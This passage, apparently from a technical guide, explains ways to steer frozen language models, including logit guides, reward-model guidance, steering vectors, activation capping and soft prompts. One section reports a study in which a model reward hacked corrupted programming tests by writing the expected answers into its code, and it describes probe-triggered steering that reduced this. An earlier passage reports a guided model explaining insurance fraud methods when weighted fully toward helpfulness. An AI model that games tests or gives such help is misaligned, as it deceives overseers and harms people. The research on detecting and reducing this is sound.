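A higher strength makes the attribute more likely, but it can also produce words that don't fit. Suppose "lovely" is a fourth possible token after "We will look into your", with a frozen logit of −2, and the politeness classifier gives it 0.89. Its adjustment at strength 1 is then +2.

| Strength | concern | complaint | bill | lovely |
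|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% |

At strength 5, the model will usually describe whatever it promises to look into for the customer as "lovely". Each adjustment grows in proportion to the strength while the frozen model's logits stay the same, so at a high enough strength the token the classifier scores highest becomes the most likely, however badly it fits.

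An and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen reading level by adding a fixed amount to the logits of suitable tokens. Accuracy rose from 64.7% when they added 1.0 to 84.5% when they added 1.5, but fell at 2.0 and 2.5. They attribute the fall to words that suited the reading level but not the sentence.

Developers can limit the damage by adjusting only the tokens that the frozen model ranks highest and excluding the rest. With a cutoff of three tokens, "lovely" could never appear in the example. *SyRuP* (2026) uses this kind of cutoff to make models follow their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. It adds a trained reward score to each remaining token's logit, plus an adjustment based on how much the system prompt changes that logit compared with a neutral prompt. But if the cutoff is tight and the frozen model ranks every polite word below it, no strength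 setting will produce one.

### Access, reuse and running cost

The basic methods need access only to the logits, but few hosted services provide it. A setting that adds a fixed bias to chosen tokens isn't enough, because the right adjustment changes from one token to the next.

A developer can reuse one guide with several base models if they all divide text into the same tokens. Otherwise an adjustment meant for "concern" would change the probability of some unrelated word. Even with a shared vocabulary, the guide may work less well with a new model. Yang and Klein trained their couplet classifiers on 10 million passages from GPT-2 Medium, so the predictions reflect how that model tends to finish a line, and another model might finish it differently.

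The supplier can also combine guides for separate attributes, for example by adding the adjustments from a politeness classifier to those from one that discourages legal topics. This follows from Bayes' rule if the two attributes are independent for any given text.

The main drawback is that the guide has to process every token. Krause and colleagues' guide has 345 million weights and runs twice per token, alongside a model with 1.5 billion weights. Based on these sizes, the guide should add about 46% to the computation. The measured time per token rose by 58%, from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. An older method, which applies a classifier's gradients to hidden states, took 3.116 seconds per token. A guide also needs memory for its weights and its own KV cache.

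### Small reward models that guide larger ones

Recent work uses guides trained on people's preferences between replies. An ordinary reward model scores the quality of a finished reply, so it is awkward to use mid-sentence. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a partial reply may score badly just because it stops halfway through a word. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) adds that scoring every candidate token with a reward model slows generation.

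An autoregressive reward model avoids both problems because it is itself a language model and gives every possible next token a score in one run. Developers train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other, with this loss:

L = −log σ(b × [log P(better reply) − log P(worse reply)])

Here b is a fixed constant. The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so labels for whole replies are enough to train a score for each token. To guide the frozen model, the software computes

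new logit = frozen logit + (1/β) × log P_guide(x | text)

This is the same sum as in auxiliary tuning, with a strength of 1/β. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an equivalent formula for models that also take images. Its practical reason for the approach is that a developer can often afford to fine-tune a model with 1 or 7 billion weights but not one with 70 billion.

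In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a 7-billion-weight guide to steer a frozen Alpaca model with 65 billion weights, which adds roughly 11% to the computation per token. The guide takes as input how much importance to give helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas an earlier method, GenARM, needs a separate guide for each goal. In a test with three goals, a 7-billion-weight model took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens with a single 1.1-billion-weight guide and 48 seconds with three separate guides.

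When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, the guided model refused with all the weight on harmlessness, but described several methods with all the weight on helpfulness. A company that lets customers choose the weighting would have to restrict its range.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) improve on this design in *UniARM*. They measure success by hypervolume, which is higher when replies score well across many balances of the two goals. Their guide scored 129.2 with a frozen 7-billion-weight model, while two methods that combine fine-tuned copies of that model scored 68.5 and 88.7. With the frozen 65-billion-weight model, the same guide scored only slightly higher, at 131.8. Hypervolume therefore seems to depend mostly on the guide, and it reveals little about whether the larger model kept its knowledge or reasoning ability.

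Reward models, not people, produced these scores. Xie and colleagues also describe using reward models to label training pairs, so a guide could have learned to produce text that those models score highly rather than text that people prefer. They didn't fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model for comparison, because of the cost. The experiments are good evidence that a small guide can influence a much larger model, but they don't establish that it can replace retraining.

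### What token-by-token choices miss

A guide can intervene too late. Suppose the supplier's assistant has written "We can't comment while this matter is before the", and "court" has a logit of 6 while all the other tokens combined are equivalent to one token with a logit of 1. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "court" lowers its probability only from 99.3% to 95.3%. The guide needed to act several words earlier. Yang and Klein's classifier can do so in principle, because it predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, but they warn that it can't guarantee this outcome.

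Some properties can only be judged across the whole reply. An explanation of a new tariff could be neutral in every sentence and still fail to mention the customers who will pay more. Zhang and colleagues argue that adjusting one token at a time interferes with a model's ability to plan its content. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) notes that token-level methods in general tend to produce text that is locally coherent but may be poor overall.

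The alternative is to score longer stretches of text, up to complete replies. In best-of-k, the model writes several replies and a reward model picks the best. With eight replies, generation takes eight times the computation, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) also scores complete replies. Its method aims for a distribution that stays close to the frozen model's but favours replies with higher rewards, and it only requires sampling text from the model. Token-level guidance suits tone and vocabulary, which develop gradually, but rules about the content of a whole reply need to be checked against the whole reply.

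### Steering with word counts

An and colleagues' word-count method, SWAI, compares each token's odds of appearing in text with the wanted attribute and in other text, and divides the log of the ratio by an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose "kindly" appears 30 times in 100,000 tokens of polite text and 3 times in 100,000 tokens of other text. The log ratio is about 2.3 and the uncertainty is √(1/30 + 1/3), or 0.61, which gives a score of 3.8. A word that appears 10 times and once has the same ratio but scores only 2.2, because there is less evidence for it. (The actual method also smooths the counts.)

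At each step, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the best scores. This multiplies the odds of choosing any of those 50 over any other token by about 4.5. GPT-4o judged whether the generated text had the intended attribute. The comparison included DExperts, which adjusts the logits by the difference between two fine-tuned models, one trained on wanted text and the other on unwanted text.

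| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 37.1% | 56.7% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% |

The scores depend on the right words. When An and colleagues used the table for advanced texts to generate elementary ones, accuracy at the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

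The comparison with other methods is weaker than it appears in the table. The frozen models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which puts written instructions at a disadvantage. The percentages for reading level and politeness are consistent with a test set of 97 texts for the written instruction but 77 for GeDi and DExperts, so the methods may not have been tested on the same texts. On toxicity, DExperts had higher recall than SWAI (58% against 38%) and a slightly higher F1 score. SWAI raised perplexity from 18.6 to 25.9 on the politeness task but lowered it on reading level.

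Three people checked the reading levels and agreed with the intended level about 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o and about 33% for guessing among three levels. They appear to have read only 17 texts per level. For a company with labelled text, word counts are an easy method to try first, at least for attributes that depend on vocabulary.

### Controlling sentiment and topic together

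The supplier wants a neutral tone and no mention of the lawsuit, so it needs two kinds of control at once. Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested a way of combining separately trained parts in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*. Their method adds the outputs of QLoRA adapters inside the model's layers, so it doesn't work on the logits, but it relies on the same idea that separate adjustments can simply be summed. With two adapters and scaling factors s₁ and s₂, a layer computes

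h = W₀x + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x

Averaging the adapters' matrices first would take less compute to run, but it introduces the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which combine matrices that weren't trained together. Adding the adapters' outputs usually controlled a single attribute better.

Lorandi and Belz trained three adapters on sets of reviews to control sentiment and two on news and encyclopedia text to control topic. They tested the adapters on short openings from the same datasets and on unfamiliar material (academic sentence openings and image captions). The table gives averages over Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the last row, a text counts only if both its sentiment and topic are right.

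| Control and test material | No adapter | One adapter | Summed adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, familiar | 61.7% | 91.8% (Yelp reviews) | 93.3% (three adapters) |
| Sentiment, unfamiliar | 56.6% | 79.6% (Yelp reviews) | 78.1% (three adapters) |
| Topic, familiar | 57.7% | 86.4% (AG News) | 83.6% (two adapters) |
| Topic, unfamiliar | 37.5% | 57.5% (AG News) | 52.5% (two adapters) |
| Both, unfamiliar | 19.9% | 24.5% (all sentiment data) | 25.4% (one for sentiment, one for topic) |

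On sentiment, summing the three adapters beat using the specialised one alone in seven of nine comparisons on familiar text, but the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar text. On topic, the adapter trained on AG News did better alone on both familiar and unfamiliar text.

Control of both attributes at once was poor. With two sentiments and four topics, guessing would get 12.5% right. The summed adapters got 25.4%, hardly better than an adapter trained only on sentiment, although each adapter could control its own attribute in the same model. On the academic openings, Llama 3 got 88% of sentiments right when asked only for sentiment, and 62% of topics right when asked only for topic. If the two were independent, about 55% of texts should have both right, but only 36% did when the model was asked for both. The supplier would therefore have to test its tone and topic controls together, even if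 each had passed its own test.

All these percentages come from automatic classifiers. The three that judged topic were all trained on AG News, so they might favour the adapter trained on the same dataset. Lorandi and Belz checked this by having a general language model, Command R+, judge the topics again. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.9, and the ranking of methods hardly changed, but the scores themselves did. Llama 3 without an adapter rose from 58.5% to 73.2% on familiar topics, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge.

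Lorandi and Belz didn't repeat the check for sentiment, where the classifiers had learned from two of the three datasets used to train the adapters. A sentiment classifier also doesn't penalise repetition. With the three summed adapters on Llama 3.1, only 37% of the three-word sequences in the output were distinct, and a text that repeats the same praise for the food would still count as positive. They acknowledge that human evaluation would give a more nuanced picture.

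## Steering by changing hidden states

A logit adjustment comes at the end of the model's calculation for a token. Engineers can also intervene earlier by changing the hidden states that the logits are computed from. Later layers process the changed states, and attention carries their effects to later tokens, so one change can affect the wording, tone and direction of a whole reply. The methods differ mostly in how much they train, from steering vectors, which need no training, to the most elaborate designs, which train a second language model.

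### Steering vectors

Engineers often compute a steering vector by a method called Contrastive Activation Addition. They collect N pairs of texts, one with the wanted trait and one without it. They record a hidden state for each text at a chosen layer and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

This gives the same result as subtracting the mean hidden state of one set from that of the other. While the model writes, the software adds the vector at that layer, multiplied by a strength λ:

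h → h + λv

A negative λ pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose the electricity supplier wants calmer replies, and hidden states have only two numbers. In one pair, the calm reply gives (4, 3) and the irritable one gives (1, 2). In another, they give (5, 1) and (2, 2). The differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so their average, v, is (3, 0). The second numbers in the differences cancel out because they had no consistent link with calmness. If the model starts a new reply with a hidden state of (1, 4), adding v moves it to (4, 4), where the first number matches that of a calm reply. Adding v at a strength of 5 would move it to (16, 4), far from anything the later layers received in training.

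Steering depends on which hidden states are used to build the vector, as well as which texts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the injection method fixed and varied only the hidden states, which substantially changed how often steering worked. The strongest vectors came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. Whether the behaviour had already appeared in the text mattered less.

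### Following a classifier's gradient

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a method Dathathri and colleagues built for GPT-2 in 2019, computes a new change to the hidden states for each token, whereas a steering vector is the same for every token. PPLM uses a small classifier, with about 4,000 trained parameters, to estimate the probability that a text has an attribute such as a positive tone. To steer toward a topic, the developer can use a list of words instead.

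The method changes the keys and values in the KV cache, which the model consults for every later token. If H stands for the stored keys and values, and Δ for the change to them, each step computes

Δ → Δ + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log P(a | H + Δ)

Here Δ starts at zero, α is the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. The software repeats the update 3 to 10 times, generates one token using H + Δ, and starts again for the next token. Every step sends a gradient back through the frozen model, which is why this type of method was so slow in Krause and colleagues' comparison.

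Without a safeguard, the steps soon lead to hidden states that score well with the classifier but produce unrealistic text. PPLM therefore adds a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the original model's. It also blends the two sets of probabilities when it samples:

P(token) ∝ P_changed^0.9 × P_original^0.1

Exponents between 0.8 and 0.95 on the steered model's probabilities worked well. Suppose the steered model gives "lovely" and "concern" a probability of 50% each, while the original model gives "lovely" 0.1% and "concern" 50%. If we consider only these two words, the blend gives "lovely" 35% and "concern" 65%. Words that are very unlikely under the original model can still appear, but less often than they would without the blend.

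### Training a network to write the changes

In 2020 Brown and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with a network, called a Neural Programming Interface, that learns to produce the changes. The frozen GPT-2 first generates a short stretch of text without steering. The network reads the hidden states from two layers and produces a list of numbers to add to each layer's states. GPT-2 then generates the text again with these changes. The network handles the whole stretch at once because a topic or a name can take several tokens to express.

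The training data came from GPT-2 too. The researchers ran the model hundreds of thousands of times on text from Wikipedia, Reddit and books, saved its hidden states, and labelled each example automatically with a simple check, such as whether the output contained the word "cat".

Two other networks guide the training. A content classifier predicts from hidden states whether the text will contain the target. A discriminator tries to tell altered hidden states from GPT-2's own. The steering network minimises the sum of three losses:

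L = γ L_fluency + α L_content + β L_stability

The fluency loss is low when the discriminator classifies altered hidden states as real. The content loss is low when the content classifier predicts the desired result. The stability loss is the average squared difference between the altered and original hidden states, which discourages changes unrelated to the target. Developers set the three multipliers by hand.

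The steering network can lower the content loss by exploiting flaws in the classifier instead of changing the text. To counter this, the researchers in some experiments checked the steered text for the target and kept retraining the classifier on the results.

One test measured how often the method could make GPT-2 write the word "cat" in response to 1,000 unrelated inputs. With the steering network, the word appeared in 47.6% of outputs, or 33.3% when the network was trained on only 691 examples. Unmodified GPT-2 never produced it, and a copy fine-tuned on 50,209 sentences containing "cat" produced it in only 0.2% of outputs.

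In that last comparison, the researchers always chose the token with the highest logit (top-k = 1) so that the text would match the hidden states closely. Fine-tuning could therefore have made "cat" many times more likely and still shown almost no improvement, if "cat" never became the top choice. Brown and colleagues left open whether the method needs this deterministic setting. Most assistants sample tokens at random, so their output would match the steering network's training conditions less closely.

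A second set of tests, with 500 inputs each, included PPLM and a baseline that promoted or removed target words when GPT-2 chose a token. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the target.

| Test | Unmodified GPT-2 | PPLM | Steering network | Direct word control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include "cat" | 0.0% | 23.2% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| Avoid "cat" | 38.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Avoid offensive terms | 28.4% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 16.6% |

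The steering network was best at introducing a word. For avoiding words, the crude method did at least as well, and people rated its text as more fluent. On the "cat" tests, people rated the steering network's output about as fluent as unmodified GPT-2's under the same deterministic setting.

Brown and colleagues also tested avoidance on inputs chosen because they tended to provoke slurs. A network trained on a short list of racial slurs cut their frequency from 52.1% to 0.5%, and one trained on gender slurs cut it from 90.2% to 10.3%. With a list of 116 offensive terms, the frequency fell only from 88.4% to 58.0%. They present this as a way to reduce bias, but the tests only measure how often the listed words appear. A model can avoid every slur and still give one group worse advice, and detecting that would require matched pairs of inputs.

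These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions and current assistants will mention a cat if asked. The researchers warned that their networks could ruin the output or fail to change it enough, and should never be the final check on a system's text.

### A separate vector for each input

Newer designs apply the same idea to models that can already follow instructions. In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a small language model, such as a version of GPT-2, to read each input and summarise it in one hidden state, s. A trained matrix expands s into a vector for every layer of a frozen Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and the software adds these to the hidden states of the last token:

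hˡ → hˡ + λvˡ, where (v¹, …, vᴸ) = f(s)

Training compares the steered model's answers with correct ones and passes the gradient back through the frozen model to the small model and the matrix. The aim is to improve performance on tasks such as mathematics and reasoning, where the most useful vector may differ between questions.

This attachment is much larger than a steering vector. If s has 768 numbers and the frozen model has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, the matrix alone has about 101 million trained weights. The small model also has to read every input. Kang and colleagues prove that, at equal rank, their method can make the same changes to the last token's hidden state as LoRA, but training may not find the best version of either method.

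### Adjustable strength for bias and style

An organisation may want to choose how strongly to correct a bias after training, without keeping a separate model for each setting. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, attach a small network to each layer that multiplies every number in the hidden state by a gate between 0 and 1:

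g = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

The network computes x from the hidden state, and the user sets the strength ω. At ω = 0 every gate is 1, so the hidden state doesn't change. If x is −2, the gate falls to 0.48 at ω = 0.5 and to 0.12 at ω = 1, which nearly removes the number it multiplies from the hidden state. The gates are trained only at full strength. They learn to keep information needed for the task while preventing a second classifier from predicting a protected attribute, such as gender.

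In one test, a BERT model predicted people's jobs from short biographies with names and explicit gender words removed. Probes could still identify gender from the fine-tuned model's hidden states with 67.3% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. With the gates at full strength, this fell to 58.7%, while accuracy on jobs rose from 84.6% to 85.0%. In a hate-speech classifier, the gates removed a larger share of the information about dialect, but probes could still identify dialect with 67.5% accuracy, down from 92.9%.

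A search experiment measured the search results directly, which is more useful because a model can contain information about gender that doesn't affect its results. The researchers scored relevance by the position of the first useful result, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and 0 if none of the top ten was useful. They scored fairness by how gender-neutral the results were.

| Search model | Relevance | Fairness |
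|---|---|---|
| Gates at 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| Gates at 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| Gates at 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| Gates at 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Fully fine-tuned for fairness | 0.079 | 0.972 |

One set of gates covered the whole range, and at the fairest setting it kept about twice as much relevance as full fine-tuning. However, Masoudian and colleagues tested only small models that classify or rank text, and they treated gender as having two values. They warn that such methods may not work well on data from other domains.

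For style, Xu and Sheng compute a direction from 10,000 instructions, each run with and without a system prompt that asks for the style. They then edit the matrices that write to the hidden states:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

Here r is the style direction, scaled to length 1. Changing the plus sign to a minus suppresses the style. If r is (1, 0) and α is 1.2, a layer output of (0.5, 2) becomes (1.1, 2). The edit multiplies the layer's existing output along r, whereas a steering vector adds a fixed amount. The edit causes no delay, but strictly speaking the model is no longer frozen.

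GPT-4 judged that 95% of replies from the edited Llama 3 8B had the right style, compared with 99% with a system prompt, averaged over eight styles. Quality was 7.13 out of 10 for the edit, 7.62 for the prompt and 7.89 for the unmodified model. Xu and Sheng write that the edit followed styles much more consistently than system prompts, but these figures contradict that claim. The edit did better than a prompt on combinations of two styles, following the style in 92% to 95% of replies compared with 75%. The edit was also sensitive to its strength, α. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, and quality fell to 5.23 at 1.0.

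### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most of the datasets concern a model's personality or opinions. In one, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. To build a vector for impatience, the researchers subtracted the hidden state at the letter for "in a week" from the hidden state at the letter for "now", then averaged the differences over many such questions. They randomized which letter went with which answer.

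To measure the effect of steering, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the target answer's. If steering raises this difference from −2 to 1, the effect size is +3. They measured the difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and used the slope of the best-fitting line as a measure of how steerable the behaviour was.

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Suppose it changes the logit difference on five questions by +3, +3, +2, −1 and −2. The mean change is +1, but the change is in the wrong direction on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that on several datasets, steering backfired on almost half of the inputs. Some behaviours barely changed on average.

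Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. One vector worked better when the target answer was "B", another when it was "A", and some favoured "Yes" over "No". The training data was already balanced, so more balancing wouldn't have helped. These details explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

Changing the prompt had less effect than this might suggest. The researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors from the original prompts. Steering was weaker on average, but behaviours that were easy to steer before tended to remain so, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Vectors carried over better when the model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for the supplier, which most needs its vector to work when a shouting customer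 has changed how the model responds.

Increasing the steering strength is a poor remedy for prompts that resist steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts did so at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off topic.

### Predicting which vectors will work

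Identifying weak vectors before testing them could save a company time. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined 36 of the same datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions.

In the earlier example, the differences were (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the vector (3, 0), where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. If the calm replies had given (4, 6) and (5, −2), the differences would have been (3, 4) and (3, −4). The vector would still be (3, 0), but its similarity to each difference would fall to 0.6. Adding the vector would then move most hidden states in a direction that matches neither pair well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model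 represents a behaviour.

Braun also found that reliability was higher when the two sets of hidden states overlapped less along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested a similar measure more widely in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, which covers 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They divide the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two sets:

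separation = ‖v‖² / (variance of h⁺ + variance of h⁻)

In the two-number example, the squared length is 9 and the variances add up to 1.5, so the separation is 6. With the more scattered calm replies, the variances add up to 16.5 and the separation is only 0.55.

This measure of separation had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. In artificial data where they knew the true direction of a feature, separation was high when the computed vector lay close to that direction, which may explain why separation predicts steerability. But the study is correlational, and the researchers measured only the logits of multiple-choice answers, not the quality of written replies.

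In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between separation and success was −0.045. Their measure of separation was a raw difference that ignored how scattered the examples were, so the two versions of the calm-reply example would look equally good. They also had GPT-4.1 score open-ended writing, where steering can fail in more ways than on a choice between two answers. The paper describes the measure as a difference in hidden states in one place and in trait scores in another, which makes the result harder to interpret. The supplier could use the newer measure to discard weak vectors with little effort, but it would still have to read the replies that the remaining vectors produce.

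### Side effects on the rest of the reply

The target trait became more pronounced as Bas and Novak raised the steering strength to a moderate level, then faded as they raised it further. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover strengths from 1 to 20, so a well-chosen strength would probably do less damage.

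Steering at low strengths can cause little loss of general ability. Braun cites work by Panickssery and colleagues, who tested steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that scores fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of 1 and −1. But very strong steering made open-ended text noticeably worse, which MMLU can't measure.

Braun gives two possible reasons for the damage. A large vector can move hidden states outside the range that later layers learned to process, as with (16, 4) in the earlier example. The direction may also overlap with other features, so a push towards calmness might make replies shorter or vaguer too.

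### Steering compared with a written instruction

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark for this comparison. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the broadest target is to sound enthusiastic, the next is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is to include the word "hooray". GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 on meeting the target, following the user's request and fluency. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. They used separate examples to choose the best steering strength.

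These are the average scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained by gradient | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering vectors worked as well as a plain instruction when the target was broad. When the target was exact wording, the ordinary vector almost completely failed, and even a trained one did much worse than the instruction. Performance declined similarly on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A vector could therefore help the supplier keep a calm tone, but it would be a poor way to make every reply include a specific disclaimer.

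How well steering works also depends on the target. In Bas and Novak's study, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot easily supply the facts and vocabulary that a specific character needs.

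Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, attribute part of the gap to applying vectors with the same strength at every token. They found that a successful prompt changes a model's hidden states a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They then trained a small component to estimate the right strength for each token from its hidden state, so that steering would imitate the prompt. Their method beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them.

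### Steering only past a threshold

A simpler way to spare most tokens is to have a monitor switch steering on only when its score passes a threshold. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*. They used a method called activation capping:

h → h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

The vector v has length 1 and represents the direction of the unwanted behaviour, so v · h is a linear probe's score for the hidden state h. If the score is below the threshold τ, the software leaves h unchanged. If the score is above τ, the software subtracts just enough of v to bring it down to τ. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, a hidden state of (1.5, 4) stays the same, while (5, 4) becomes (2, 4). Subtracting a constant 3v would have the same effect on the second state, but it would also move the first to (−1.5, 4), even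 though its score was already below the threshold.

The researchers wanted to stop Qwen3.5-27B from reward hacking on programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests. The model could pass these tests only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. Its attempts could run to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens. The researchers found the steering direction by contrasting sentences in which the model moved towards cheating with sentences in which it declined to cheat. They had only 103 labelled attempts, 42 of them successful hacks.

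Without any intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly affecting the model's ability to solve the original problems. A prompt that listed principles against reward hacking reduced cheating to 2%.

The best result came from a vector that the researchers trained with gradients to make cheating sentences less likely and honest ones more likely. With this vector, the model never cheated in the tests and solved 82% of the original problems. The researchers added the vector at every token of the model's reasoning, without a threshold. Using a threshold changed the model's hidden states less in this experiment, but it didn't give the strongest control or the highest solve rate.

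Steering also had no clear advantage over the written principles. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to weaken in long tasks, when software condenses the earlier text or several agents receive conflicting instructions, and they warn that hostile users may be able to override the prompts. These concerns are reasonable, although the prompt worked well on tasks that were already long. The study covers only one model, and another language model supplied the labels.

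The directions also reduced reward hacking on 309 questions unrelated to programming, although the gradient-trained vectors needed new training examples for this. When the researchers steered the model towards reward hacking while it wrote short stories, the main characters lied more often, and steering it away made them lie somewhat less. The direction therefore represents something broader than cheating on tests, and a company that used it would also change other behaviour.

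Threshold-triggered steering has the same weaknesses as the monitor that controls it. If the probe misses a case, the steering doesn't switch on. A false alarm usually does less harm than in a blocking system, because a score just over the threshold causes only a small change. Scores on the non-programming questions had a different range, so Meek and colleagues had to set aside 91 other questions to choose new thresholds.

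## Learning a prompt as vectors

Meek and colleagues found that a written list of principles cut reward hacking about as much as most of their steering vectors did. But a written instruction has to be made of real words, and someone has to find the right ones. Prompt tuning removes both requirements by using gradients to train a soft prompt, which is made of vectors.

### Training the vectors

Suppose the electricity supplier has several thousand calm, neutral replies written by its best agents. Engineers choose a prompt length k, say 20, and fill 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers with starting values. For each example, the software turns a 30-token customer message into embeddings, places the 20 vectors before them and runs the frozen model on all 50 positions. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with the agent's reply and passes the gradient back through every layer to the 20 vectors,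 which are the only numbers that change. The loss is

L(P) = −Σ log p(y | P, x)

where P stands for the prompt vectors, x for a message and y for the reply to it, and the sum runs over the training examples. Fine-tuning can minimise the same loss by changing the model's weights instead.

At 4,096 numbers per vector, a prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trained numbers. A prompt of 400 vectors has 1,638,400, which take about 3.3 megabytes to store at two bytes each. The vectors also use as much of the model's input limit as the same number of tokens would.

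Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5 models of several sizes, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. It lagged behind full fine-tuning on the smaller models and matched it at 11 billion weights. At that size, a single trained vector gave strong results. Most smaller models needed more vectors, but using more than 20 helped little at any size. One frozen model can also run several prompts for the same task side by side, and their answers can be combined by majority vote. With five prompts, this scored 91.3, compared with an average of 90.5 for the individual prompts.

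Starting values matter more when the model is small or examples are scarce. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes training soft prompts that help a model find objects in specialised images, with ten labelled images per task. Starting from the embedding of a single space character, which leaves the prompt's meaning unchanged, gave an average detection score of 12.4. Starting from the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary gave 7.5, lower than the 8.9 the model scored with no soft prompt.

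### Trained vectors at every layer

In prompt tuning, the frozen model computes everything above the first layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, train the prompt's hidden states at every layer as well:

hᵢ = Pᵢ if position i is in the prefix; otherwise the frozen model computes hᵢ as usual

In practice, the trained numbers are keys and values that go straight into the KV cache, as if the model had read some text before the customer's message. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each prefix position needs a key and a value at every layer, each with 1,024 numbers. A ten-position prefix therefore has 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 trained numbers, compared with 10,240 for a ten-vector soft prompt.

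Li and Liang tested GPT-2 medium on writing restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written text, much higher than the 62.2 scored by ten trained vectors at the input alone. Doubling the input vectors to 20 didn't help. Lester and colleagues may have later succeeded with input vectors because they used larger models, since GPT-2 medium has only 345 million weights and the small models in Lester's tests also did poorly.

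Prefixes were also harder to train. Updating a prefix's numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller table of numbers together with a large network that expanded it into the prefix. After training, they kept only the prefix.

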